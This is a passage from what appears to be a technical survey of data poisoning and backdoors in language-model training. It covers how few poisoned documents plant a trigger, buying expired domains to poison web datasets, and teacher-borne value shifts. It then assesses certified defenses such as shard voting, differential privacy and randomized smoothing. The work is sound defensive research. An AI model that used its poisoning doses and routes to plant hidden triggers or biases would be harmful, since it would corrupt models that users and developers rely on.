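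Real attacks may be less mild than this. The 51% came from a simplified model in which only one score changes. The best test on real text could use both teachers' exact probabilities for every word, and small differences add up over a long response. If that test were 75% accurate, half of the examples would count as replaced. Such a test can easily tell which teacher wrote a response even when the response looks harmless to every human reader. The company cannot run the test because it has no honest copy of the teacher.

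### How few documents plant a trigger

For attacks that insert examples, the most important count comes from Souly and colleagues. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly and colleagues asked whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

The gibberish experiment described earlier used models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and double that amount. Each of these eight setups was run with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random, three times per combination, for 72 models in all.

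They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output, a measure of how improbable text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents worked about equally well on the 600-million-parameter model and the largest one, even though they made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training tokens, more than twenty times their share for the largest.

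A second set of experiments resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, using poisoned examples to teach it to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again predicted the attack's success much better than their share of the training data did. Putting many of them in the same batch made the attack somewhat less efficient, perhaps because the model then took fewer training steps on poisoned data.

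The fine-tuning experiments are closest to the running case. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the German switch with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time. A Llama model that learned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger showed the same pattern. In the formulas they fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so it hardly grows at all. Training settings made a bigger difference. In the 1,000-example dataset, lowering the learning rate raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

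The study tested only fairly simple backdoors. It leaves open whether more complex behaviors need more data, and whether a trigger planted in pretraining would survive the full safety training of a commercial model. In a small simulation of such training, the German trigger mostly did not survive. The study did not test a behavior that is always on, so its 250-document result does not show how much data a value shift needs.

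### Why number matters for triggers and share for shifts

A toy model shows why the two kinds of attack may follow different rules. Let $\tau$ be the strength of a triggered behavior and $\mu$ the strength of an always-on lean. Both start at 0, and the attacker's goal is 1. Each training example moves the quantity it affects a small fraction $\eta$ of the way toward that example's target.

Only poisoned examples contain the trigger, so clean ones leave $\tau$ where it is. After $m$ poisoned examples,

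$$\tau = 1 - (1-\eta)^m,$$

and the size of the dataset does not appear. But every example bears on $\mu$. Poisoned examples pull it toward 1 and clean ones pull it back toward 0, so with a poisoned share $p$, it settles around

$$\mu \approx p.$$

Doubling the dataset with clean examples then halves the lean and leaves the trigger intact.

This fits Draganov and colleagues' finding that the strength of their attack depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. It also fits some of Souly and colleagues' results. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about a hundred examples that directly contradicted the planted behavior (German questions with English answers) cut the trigger's success to below 30%. But ordinary clean data can also weaken a backdoor, although the toy model treats it as neutral. When all the poison came first, a long run of clean fine-tuning reduced the Llama model's backdoor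 to almost nothing. The contrast between number and share is plausible but not established, because it rests on separate studies with different models and data.

Whether clean data contradicts the behavior may matter more than the trigger itself. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier attack in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to give a chosen phrase negative associations. A bias about one obscure company could work the same way, because most clean datasets never mention that company. The company training the model should therefore check how many of its clean examples would counteract each shift it fears.

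### What real attackers can reach

An outsider can cheaply buy control of a small part of a web-scale dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied large image collections distributed as lists of web addresses. Some of those addresses belong to domains that have since expired, and whoever buys such a domain decides what later downloaders receive from it. At 2023 prices, \$60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset they priced, which is about 40,000 images for LAION-400M. On the day COYO-700M came out, domains hosting 0.1% of its images were for sale for less than \$1,000 in total.

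The researchers bought some of these domains, served no images from them and logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none. Six of the ten datasets they first studied later adopted integrity checks, which confirm that a downloaded file matches the one the curator indexed. These checks don't catch a file that was already poisoned when the supplier provided it.

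Shares of 0.01% to 0.1% would be 5 to 50 examples in a set of 50,000. An outsider who controls so few examples resembles the replacing attacker, and a limit on the number of poisoned examples suits that threat well. The biasing attacker needs to be inside the supply chain.

Many parties hold such positions. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists insiders, annotation pipelines, shared datasets and model repositories among the routes an attacker can use. It also describes the Russian-linked Pravda network, which has placed manipulated content in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may later collect it as training data. This shows an intention to influence what people read and what models are trained on, but not how much any model has changed as a result.

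Current training methods can give a single supplier access to every training example. Kim and Choi write that much of post-training now relies on language models as judges and on a form of reinforcement learning that compares the scores of several answers to the same prompt. The pipeline of *Ministral 3* likewise depends on one teacher and one reward model. If an attacker corrupts such a model, or sells its output to the company, the poison reaches all 50,000 examples through ordinary deliveries. Gaining that position is probably harder than buying an expired domain, but the attacker has to do it only once, and if we count by vendor, the whole attack has size one.

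## Compute a guarantee on the number of corrupted examples

Most guarantees about the number of corrupted examples come from a vote among models trained on different parts of the data. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes voting as the most popular strategy for provable protection against poisoning. The main alternative is differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much a few examples can influence the model.

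### Voting over shards

Levine and Feizi designed Deep Partition Aggregation for image classifiers. It uses a hash to split the data into $S$ shards, and the models trained on them vote on each answer. To certify an answer, the company subtracts the runner-up's votes from the winner's. If the lead is at least $2k+1$, no attacker who adds or removes up to $k$ examples can change the answer.

Adding or removing one example changes one shard, so at most one model changes its vote. In the worst case that model switches from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. After $k$ such switches, a lead of $2k+1$ shrinks to one, so the winner doesn't change. Suppose 500 models vote on a favorite animal, with 400 votes for the dolphin and 60 for the owl. The lead is 340, so the certified radius is 169, because 169 switches leave a lead of two and 170 would leave a tie.

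The proof assumes that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on its shard. It also requires that each model depend only on the contents of its own shard. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each shard and fix the random seed before training. They give every shard a different seed so the models are less likely to make the same mistakes.

The first results varied a lot with the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs, the figure was nine. Photographs are harder to classify than digits, so each model needs a larger shard of the training data, which leaves fewer models to vote.

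Later methods changed how the models share data or count votes. Bagging trains each model on a random subset, which may overlap with the others, and its bounds are probabilistic, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Finite aggregation, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, uses each example in several models, following a fixed pattern. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) added a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading answers, so models that first voted for other answers still affect the result.

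### From one label to a whole response

Ghitu and Wicker extended voting to language models, which choose one token at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for the fifth token no longer applies if the attacker can change the second. Their method has all the models vote on the first token, appends the winner to the prompt, and repeats. The radius of a response is the smallest radius among its tokens. The models can also vote on phrases of several tokens at once. This is faster when the goal is to rule out a harmful phrase, but the votes may be split among many slightly different wordings.

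The lead over the runner-up gives the radius for stability, the property that no token changes. This is a strict standard, because swapping one harmless opening word for another breaks it. Validity only requires that a response stay out of a specified harmful set, and an attacker usually needs more changes to violate it. Targeted Partition Aggregation computes how many. The attack that needs the fewest changes takes votes from the current leader and gives them to the harmful answer. Once the leader ties with the second-place answer, the attacker takes votes from both, and so on down the ranking.

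Suppose 100 models vote on which account should receive a payment, with 60 votes for account A, 30 for B and 10 for C. B ties with A if 15 votes switch from A to B, so A still wins if at most 14 votes change. If C is the attacker's account, 26 votes must switch from A to C for it to win, which leaves 34 for A and 36 for C.

### Five hundred models that choose tools

The main experiment is the same size as the running case. Ghitu and Wicker took 50,000 examples of an AI agent calling software tools, limited to the 150 most common tools, and split them into 500 shards of 100. They used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA to train a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on each shard. The harmful set for each test case contained every valid tool call except the one the ensemble made.

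| | All layers adapted | Last three layers adapted | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median certified radius | 249 | 163 | none |
| Correct tool chosen | 67% | 54% | 40% |
| Time per answer on one GPU | 150 seconds | about 25 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

A radius of 249 is practically the maximum for 500 shards, so nearly all 500 models agreed in at least half of the test cases. The delay is long because the models run one after another. Running them in parallel would cut the delay back to about 0.3 seconds but require far more hardware. The accuracy comparison has no model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the company would lose by splitting its data.

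An attacker who adds 250 examples exceeds this certificate by one. (Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the answer with the lower index, so a unanimous winner with the lowest index would survive 250 additions.) An attacker who swaps in 250 examples makes 500 changes in symmetric difference, well outside the certificate. With 1,000 shards of 50, the maximum radius would be 499, which covers the 250 additions but is one short of the 500 changes made by swapping.

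The attack might well fail anyway. The certificate assumes that every poisoned example reaches a different shard, which an attacker who knows the hash function could arrange. If the 250 examples are spread at random, they reach only about 197 of the 500 shards, too few to outvote the rest if the rest agree. Most of the affected shards would contain just one poisoned example, whereas Souly and colleagues needed at least 50 to plant a trigger reliably in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

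### Preference tuning with 20 shards

Ghitu and Wicker also split a public preference dataset about helpful and harmless answers into 20 shards and trained three small models on it by direct preference optimization. With 20 votes, the largest possible radius is nine. The table gives the range over the three models.

| Property and method | First tokens certified, $k=1$ | First tokens certified, $k=9$ | Average certified length, $k=1$ | Average certified length, $k=9$ |
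|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability, plain vote | 86–95% | 10–46% | about 6 tokens | under 1 token |
| Stability, run-off | 100% | 42–62% | about 8 tokens | about 1 token |
| Validity, one prompt at a time | 100% | 26–55% | 20–25 tokens | 8–9 tokens |
| Validity, 100 prompts together | 100% | 93–99% | 26–27 tokens | 21–23 tokens |

The last row comes from a collective certificate, in which one attacker must use the same nine changes against a whole batch of prompts. Corrupting the shards that flip one prompt may not flip another, so an optimization program searches for the set of shards that flips the most prompts. The result bounds how many of the 100 prompts can fail, without identifying which ones. A value shift is a pattern over many prompts, so a collective certificate is closer to what the company needs than a certificate for one response.

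Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than preference training. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the training method, because one used 500 shards and a choice among 150 tools while the other used 20 shards and open-ended conversation.

They also ran an attack far larger than the certificate covers. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" triggered the model to bring up immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla. In the worst case for a single model, the trigger raised mentions of Tesla by 48.9 percentage points, compared with 5.7 points for the ensemble of 20. The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons, but the proof doesn't explain this result, because every shard presumably contained about 10% poison.

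Each shard's model trained for 250 steps and the single model for 5,000, so the shard models had much less time to learn the trigger. This may explain part of the result. Voting on every token may also contribute, because it removes behavior that only a minority of models show at that token. If every model would mention Tesla in 30% of its answers, the ensemble might almost never do so. The result is encouraging evidence that the defense works against triggers, but the experiment did not include a lean that appears without one.

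### The largest share that voting can cover

The number of shards sets a ceiling on any certificate of this kind. If $N$ examples are split into shards of $m$, there are $N/m$ votes, and the lead cannot exceed that number. So $2k+1 \le N/m$, and the share of examples that the certificate covers satisfies

$$\frac{k}{N} < \frac{1}{2m}.$$

For the company's 50,000 examples, the ceiling looks like this:

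| Examples per shard | Shards | Largest radius | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 20 | 9 | 0.02% |
| 100 | 500 | 249 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5,000 | 2,499 | 5% |
| 2 | 25,000 | 12,499 | 25% |
| 1 | 50,000 | 24,999 | 50% |

The attack by Draganov and colleagues worked with 2,000 of 5,000 examples poisoned, or 40%. To certify against that share, the company would have to train every model on a single example. No shard size is small enough to certify against the biasing attacker, who changes all 50,000 examples, unless the company divides its data by supplier instead of by example.

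Bagging raises the limit only slightly. If the attacker poisons a share $p$ of the data, a random subset of $m$ examples contains no poisoned ones with probability $(1-p)^m$. More than half of the models must be trained on clean subsets, so $p$ must stay below about $0.69/m$. For subsets of 100 examples, that limit is 0.69%. Tolerating a 40% share would still require training each model on a single example.

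By the more generous count in the previous section, the distance for a lean of 0.05 standard deviations in every response is about 2,000 examples. Shards of 12 examples could cover that, since they give more than 4,100 votes. But the winner would need a lead of 4,001 votes, so about 98% of the models would have to agree, even though each learned from only 12 examples.

### Why a better defense may not exist

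A cleverer defense may be unable to beat this ceiling by much. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most efficient learner needs $n$ clean examples to answer a question correctly, then no defense can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$.

Suppose the honest data could come from either of two distributions that call for different answers, and the total variation distance between them is $\delta$. A learner must tell them apart to answer correctly. With $n$ examples, its advantage over guessing is at most about $n\delta$, so it needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$ examples. But an attacker can make a dataset of $N$ examples from the first distribution look exactly like one from the second by changing about $\delta N$ of them. A smaller $\delta$ therefore raises the minimum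 number of examples the learner needs and lowers the number the attacker has to change.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three simplified kinds of classification, including pure memorization and classes that form round Gaussian clouds. Nobody has proved it for language models. If it holds in general, voting over shards is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided its models learn as efficiently as any learner can. The way to increase the radius is then to learn more from each example. Just by changing how they augmented the training images, Wang and colleagues doubled the radius on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs without losing accuracy.

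Pretrained language models also learn from few examples, which is why 100 per shard were enough to improve tool choice so much. But a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise the ceiling only from 0.5% to 5%.

The conjecture is about one test input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate the strength of attacks on overall accuracy, because a single set of poisoned examples may be unable to harm many inputs at once. This objection seems weaker for a value shift, since one shift can push the answers to all 50 favorite-animal questions in the same direction.

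Firm results exist for some classical learning problems. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who corrupts a share $\eta$ of the training examples to cause an error on one test point. The learner chooses among rules whose variety is measured by the VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Earlier work had shown that if one of the rules is always right on clean data, the best achievable error is of order $d\eta$. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that if no rule is always right, the unavoidable error beyond that of the best rule is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors.

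Ignoring constants, these formulas give about 5% and 22% when $d = 10$ and 0.5% of the examples are poisoned. When 40% are poisoned, both formulas give more than 100%, so they provide no guarantee.

Only a learner that makes random choices can reach the second rate. If the learner is deterministic, an attacker can force an error rate near 100% by corrupting a share of order $1/\sqrt{N}$, or around 220 of 50,000 examples. Deep Partition Aggregation is deterministic, but this result is consistent with its certificates, which don't guarantee a positive radius for every question. The radius is small or zero where the vote is close, so a preference that clean data leaves almost evenly balanced is especially easy to change.

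### When every shard carries the signal

A large radius shows that the models agree, but they may agree because of the poison. If training on clean data would leave 500 models about evenly divided between two answers to a question, one answer might lead by 20 votes by chance, which would certify that answer against nine changes to the training data.

Suppose the biasing attacker now shifts every response by 0.05 standard deviations toward one answer. In a shard of 100 examples, this is a shift of half a standard error, which is far too small to notice. If each model follows the average lean of its shard, 69% of the models will choose the attacker's answer. The vote is then about 346 to 154, which certifies that answer against 95 changes, a radius about ten times that of the clean dataset.

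That certificate is mathematically correct. The company could replace 47 of the responses, or delete 95 of them, and the ensemble would still give the attacker's answer. But the honest dataset differs from the poisoned one by far more than 95 changes. A stronger signal, visible in every shard, would make the vote nearly unanimous and raise the certified radius toward 249.

Ghitu and Wicker saw a harmless version of this effect. Later phrases in their certified responses often had larger radii than earlier ones, because the models converged on stock refusals or stopped answering. They add that small shards strengthen this tendency, because each model has less data to learn anything else from.

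Real models don't simply follow the average of their shard, and most questions aren't evenly balanced. If honest models strongly prefer the dolphin, a weak lean toward the owl may not change any votes. Small shards may also fail to transmit the trait. The number-list experiments needed thousands of examples, so a model trained on 100 might not learn to prefer owls. Sharding could therefore stop some value shifts in practice, but it would also stop the models from learning subtle lessons the company wants them to learn.

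### A fixed top answer and a changing preference

The vote certifies only which answer wins, whereas a value shift changes how often a model gives each answer. Suppose every model names the dolphin 50% of the time and the owl 12%, and poisoning changes these rates to 45% and 40%. The dolphin is still every model's most likely answer, so a vote over top answers doesn't change, even though the models now name the owl more than three times as often.

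Users of the ensemble would not see this change if it always returned the winning token. Many chatbots instead sample each token, so likely tokens appear often and unlikely ones occasionally. If the company trains the ensemble only to compute certificates and then deploys one ordinary model trained on all the data, the certificates don't apply to that model.

Validity doesn't solve this problem either. It requires a list of harmful responses, and "owl" is a good answer to a question about animals. The certified lengths are also short. The plain vote certifies an average of six tokens against a single change, about enough for "My favorite animal is the owl".

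There is a way to certify sampled preferences with shards. Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, analyze a version of the method that picks one of the $S$ models at random for each answer. If $k$ changes reach at most $k$ shards, then the chance of picking an affected model is at most $k/S$. The probability of any answer can therefore change by no more than

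$$\frac{k}{S}.$$

The same bound holds for an average over any number of prompts, so it directly limits a value shift. With 500 shards, 25 added examples can raise the rate of owl answers by at most five percentage points, and 250 can raise it by at most 50. To limit the effect of the replacing attacker's 250 additions to five points, the company would need 5,000 shards, and every answer would then come from a model trained on just ten examples. The biasing attacker reaches all the shards, so the bound for that attacker is 100 points.

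### Differential privacy

Differential privacy can limit changes in probability without splitting the data. Researchers developed it to stop a model from revealing whether any one person's record was in its training set. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A randomized training procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes $E$,

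$$\Pr[M(D') \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D) \in E] + \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the $\delta$ used above for distances and shifts. A small $\varepsilon$ means one example can hardly affect the result. The usual training method, DP-SGD, takes a random batch of examples at each step, limits the length of each example's gradient, and adds random noise to the sum of these gradients.

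The outcome $E$ can be anything the company cares about, such as "the model answers owl" or "the model gives owl answers more than 60% of the time". The probabilities include the randomness of training, so applying the guarantee to the second outcome limits the chance that training produces a badly biased model. In this respect, differential privacy suits value shifts better than a certificate for the top token.

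The weakness appears when the attacker changes more than one example. Moving from the clean dataset to the poisoned one takes $k$ steps, and each step can multiply a probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$. Xie, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, use this rule, known as group privacy, to bound a model's predictions. After $k$ changes, the guarantee has weakened from $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ to

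$$\left(k\varepsilon,\; \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta\right).$$

Suppose a model trained on clean data would answer "owl" 12% of the time, averaged over possible training runs. The table below shows the rates the rule allows after poisoning, ignoring $\delta$. The rule applies both to the owl answers and to all other answers combined, and the table uses whichever gives the tighter limit.

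| $\varepsilon$ for one example | $k = 10$ | $k = 250$ | $k = 50{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 0.1 | 33% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 0.01 | 13% | 93% | practically 100% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 15% | practically 100% |

To hold the limit at 33% when all 50,000 examples change, the company would need $\varepsilon = 0.00002$. Swapping the whole dataset for any other could then multiply the probability of an outcome by at most 2.7, so fine-tuning on it would teach the model very little. The $\delta$ term can also make the guarantee useless, because with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 250 changes, the formula multiplies $\delta$ by almost 700 billion.

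This weakness arises partly because the plain rule uses only one pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, although a single training procedure satisfies the definition for many pairs. Saxena and colleagues use the whole curve of pairs, called a privacy profile, and treat additions and removals separately. They also correct an earlier improvement by Liu and colleagues, who had overlooked that $k$ examples can shift a gradient $k$ times as far as one.

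Their experiments include DP-SGD on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, with batches of about 128 images and a noise level of 3. They observe that, at these settings, random batches with noise behave much like plain Gaussian noise with a larger spread. That makes it possible to estimate the guarantee by hand. If $p$ is the clean probability of an outcome, the poisoned probability is at most about

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{k\gamma\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}\right),$$

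where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $\gamma$ is the share of the data in each batch, $T$ is the number of steps and $\sigma$ is the noise level. Eight passes through the data take 3,125 steps, so each added or removed example contributes about 0.048 to the sum in the brackets.

For a clean rate of 12%, ten changes could raise the rate of owl answers to 24%. The plain rule, with $\delta$ fixed at one in a million, would allow about 72% for the same training. Better accounting therefore helps a lot for a few changes, but it still allows 51% for 25 changes and practically any rate for 250. Keeping the 24% limit would take 25 times as much noise for 250 changes and 5,000 times as much for 50,000.

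Even the small guarantees take a lot of computation. To certify DP-SGD, Saxena and colleagues must train many models, estimate how often each prediction occurs, and check $k+1$ combinations of additions and removals. The noise that DP-SGD adds can also make the models less accurate.

Actual attacks may achieve less than the bounds permit. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, found that private learners resisted poisoning better than the theory predicted, although attacks succeeded once the attacker could poison enough examples. That resistance is unlikely to extend to the biasing attacker, because differential privacy limits what a model learns from any one example but lets it learn what the examples have in common, such as a bias that appears in all 50,000 responses.

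## Compute a guarantee on the size of the change to each example

An attacker who changes all 50,000 examples exceeds any useful limit on the number of changed examples. Other guarantees hold even if the attacker changes every example, as long as no example changes by more than a set amount. Researchers have developed them mostly for images, where the obvious measure of a change is the length of the difference between the old and new pixel values.

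### Noise on the whole training set

Randomized smoothing adds noise to the data rather than to the gradients, as differential privacy does. Researchers first used it to protect trained models. The defender adds random noise to an input many times and takes the model's most common answer, so a small malicious change to the input has little effect on the result. *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extended this to training by treating training and prediction as one function whose input includes the entire training dataset. The method worked in principle on a subset of MNIST, but its guarantees were weak.

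Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, developed the idea into a full defense against backdoors. They make up to 1,000 copies of the training set and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input value in every copy. They then train one model on each copy and let the models vote. From the votes they calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the winner's probability and an upper bound $p_B$ on the runner-up's. If $\delta_i$ is the attacker's change to example $i$, the answer is the same as it would be with clean inputs as long as

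$$\sqrt{\sum_{i} \lVert \delta_i \rVert^2} < \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The left side is the length of the whole attack when the dataset is written out as one long list of numbers. The right side is the certified radius $R$. The noise turns the clean and poisoned datasets into two clouds of possible datasets, which mostly overlap if the distance between their centers is small compared with $\sigma$. No training procedure can then reliably distinguish the two clouds, so the vote can change only a little. The company can do this calculation with the poisoned dataset.

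The number of models also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 agree, the company can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of about $2.5\sigma$. A radius of 1 therefore requires adding noise with $\sigma$ of at least 0.41 to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Weber and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning pretrained classifiers on very small datasets, such as 50 images from CIFAR-10, with a backdoor pattern of length 0.1. The vote gave the right answer with a certificate for about 24% of the test images on which the backdoor fooled an ordinary model. Accuracy on clean images fell from about 60% to 57%.

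Because noisy images are hard to learn from, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, clean each one with a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to remove noise, before training on it. The proof still holds because it allows any processing after the noise is added. They trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models this way, and accuracy on clean data ranged from 92% with little noise to 58% with a lot. In one test, light noise cut an attack's success rate from 99% to zero and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points. That attack used a few poisoned images to change the model's answer for one test image, so the result is little evidence of how well the defense handles a slight bias in every example.

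### One budget for 50,000 examples

The radius is a single budget for the whole dataset. If the attacker moves $r$ examples by a distance $\delta$ each, the attack has a total length of $\delta\sqrt{r}$, so the certificate covers it only if

$$\delta < \frac{R}{\sqrt{r}}.$$

| Examples changed | Largest change to each, for $R = 1$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.063 |
| 50,000 | 0.0045 |

In a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.0045 is enough to move one color value of one pixel by one step out of 255. An attacker who moved two values by one step each in every image would exceed the budget.

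The square root comes from the same arithmetic by which a small shift accumulates across many responses. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations in each of 50,000 responses added up to 11.2 standard errors. To certify against that shift, the company would need a radius above 11.2, which requires noise about 4.5 times as large as the natural variation between responses.

Noise that strong would also hide differences of the same size that the company wants the model to learn, because the proof applies to all differences of that size.

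### Limits on number and size together

Rose and Oprea (October 2026) limit four things at once: how many training examples the attacker can change, how far each input can move, how far each label can move, and how far the attacker can alter the test input. The attacker may replace examples but not add or remove any. Their defense trains each model on a random bag of $k$ examples, adds noise to the inputs and, in some experiments, occasionally replaces a label with a random one. They then bound how different a clean bag and a poisoned bag can look after the noise, averaging over the number of poisoned examples that a bag may contain.

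Bags help because most of them contain few poisoned examples. In a test on telling handwritten ones from sevens, Rose and Oprea allowed changes of length 1 to the test image and to 2% of the 13,007 training images. Their method kept certified accuracy above 45%. RAB was useless once more than 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, because each of its models trains on all the poisoned images and hiding them would take far more noise.

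The limit on size has to be small to make a difference. On the full set of ten digits, the method could certify against many more changed images with a limit of 1 per image than with no limit, but a limit of 2 was hardly better than none. Label noise improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes. In the task of telling ones from sevens, it helped extend the certificates to attacks that change both the images and the labels of 3.5% of the training examples.

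These experiments involve small poisoned shares, but the same calculation works for an attacker who changes every example. Each bag then contains $k$ changed examples, so the total change in a bag is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{k}$ and the limit for each example becomes

$$\epsilon < \frac{R}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The guarantee no longer depends on the size of the full dataset. With $R = 1$ and bags of 100, the attacker may change every example by up to 0.1, more than twenty times what RAB allows.

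This approach can also bound a change in an average, which is what a value shift is. Suppose again that each response is a single score with standard deviation 1 and the attacker shifts all the scores by 0.05. The company adds noise with $\sigma = 1$, trains many models on random bags and picks one at random for each answer. If clean data would give owl answers 12% of the time, the rate after poisoning is at most

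$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.12) + 0.05\sqrt{k}\right).$$

| Examples per model | Highest possible rate of owl answers |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 66% |
| 50,000 | practically 100% |

With 100 examples per model, the company gets a meaningful limit on an attack that affects the whole dataset, but each model has only those 100 noisy examples to learn from. The calculation also incorrectly treats a response as a number.

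### Tracking every model that training could reach

Abstract Gradient Training, developed by Sosnin and colleagues, follows an ordinary training run step by step and keeps a lower and an upper bound on every parameter, without adding noise or taking a vote. At each step it computes the smallest and largest gradients that any allowed dataset could produce, given the current bounds, and updates the bounds. At the end, the bounds enclose every model that training could have reached. If all these models give the same answer to a question, that answer is certified. Sosnin and colleagues describe similar work by Lorenz and colleagues in which the attacker may slightly change all the training examples, as the biasing attacker does.

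The bounds can grow much faster than the true range of the parameters. Consider a model with one parameter $\theta$ that training moves toward the average $\bar{x}$ of the data:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha(\theta - \bar{x}).$$

If the attacker can move every data point by up to $\epsilon$, the average moves by at most $\epsilon$, and so does the final $\theta$. But a simple interval calculation treats the two $\theta$s on the right as if they could take different values. If $\theta$ is uncertain by $w$ in either direction before a step, the calculated uncertainty after it is

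$$(1+\alpha)w + \alpha\epsilon.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound after 100 steps is almost $14{,}000\,\epsilon$, while the true uncertainty never exceeds $\epsilon$. Tighter calculations track more of these dependencies but take longer.

Sosnin and colleagues removed this slack in their later work on exact certification. They wrote the attacker's changes, the whole training run and the final test as one mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it gives the most harmful dataset that the threat model allows. In one case, changing 50 of 320 target values by at most 0.5 each was enough to stop a regression model from converging.

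So far this works only for tiny models. The experiments used a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training points. On one dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped at most five labels. Earlier methods based on looser bounds certified 0% accuracy in all of these experiments. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those in the earlier studies. Each certificate also applies to only one choice of starting parameters and one order of the data. A language model with a billion parameters and 50,000 training examples is far beyond the exact method.

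### Training on the worst nearby example

A company may only need to prove that its model still performs well on clean data, not that the model is unchanged. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) proves a guarantee of this kind. The attacker can change every training input by up to $\epsilon$ but must leave every label correct. The defender uses adversarial training, which searches near each example for the input with the highest loss and trains on that input instead.

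Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the clean distribution and $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ the poisoned one. For any classifier $f$, the theorem states that

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}(f, \mathcal{D}) \le \mathcal{R}_{\text{adv}}(f, \widehat{\mathcal{D}}).$$

The left side is the natural risk, the average loss on clean data. The right side is the adversarial risk, the average of the highest loss within $\epsilon$ of each poisoned example. Every clean example lies within $\epsilon$ of its poisoned version, so the highest loss in that neighborhood is at least as large as the loss on the clean example. Averaging over all examples gives the inequality.

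The theorem's bound does not depend on the number of changed examples, so it is just as good when the attacker changes all of them. The company can also estimate the right side of the bound from the poisoned data it has.

The guarantee depends on choosing $\epsilon$ well. If $\epsilon$ is smaller than the attacker's changes, the bound fails, and if it is much larger, the bound becomes loose. In practice the search for the worst input is approximate, and the model has to generalize from a finite sample. Tao and colleagues cite experiments in which adversarial training made backdoor attacks stronger, so a company that uses it to defend against this attacker might help one who plants backdoors.

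### An example with 10,000 weak features

Tao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a simple classification problem. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature with mean $y$, and many weak features with mean $0.01y$. All features have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but if there are 10,000 of them, together they carry as much information about the label as the strong feature.

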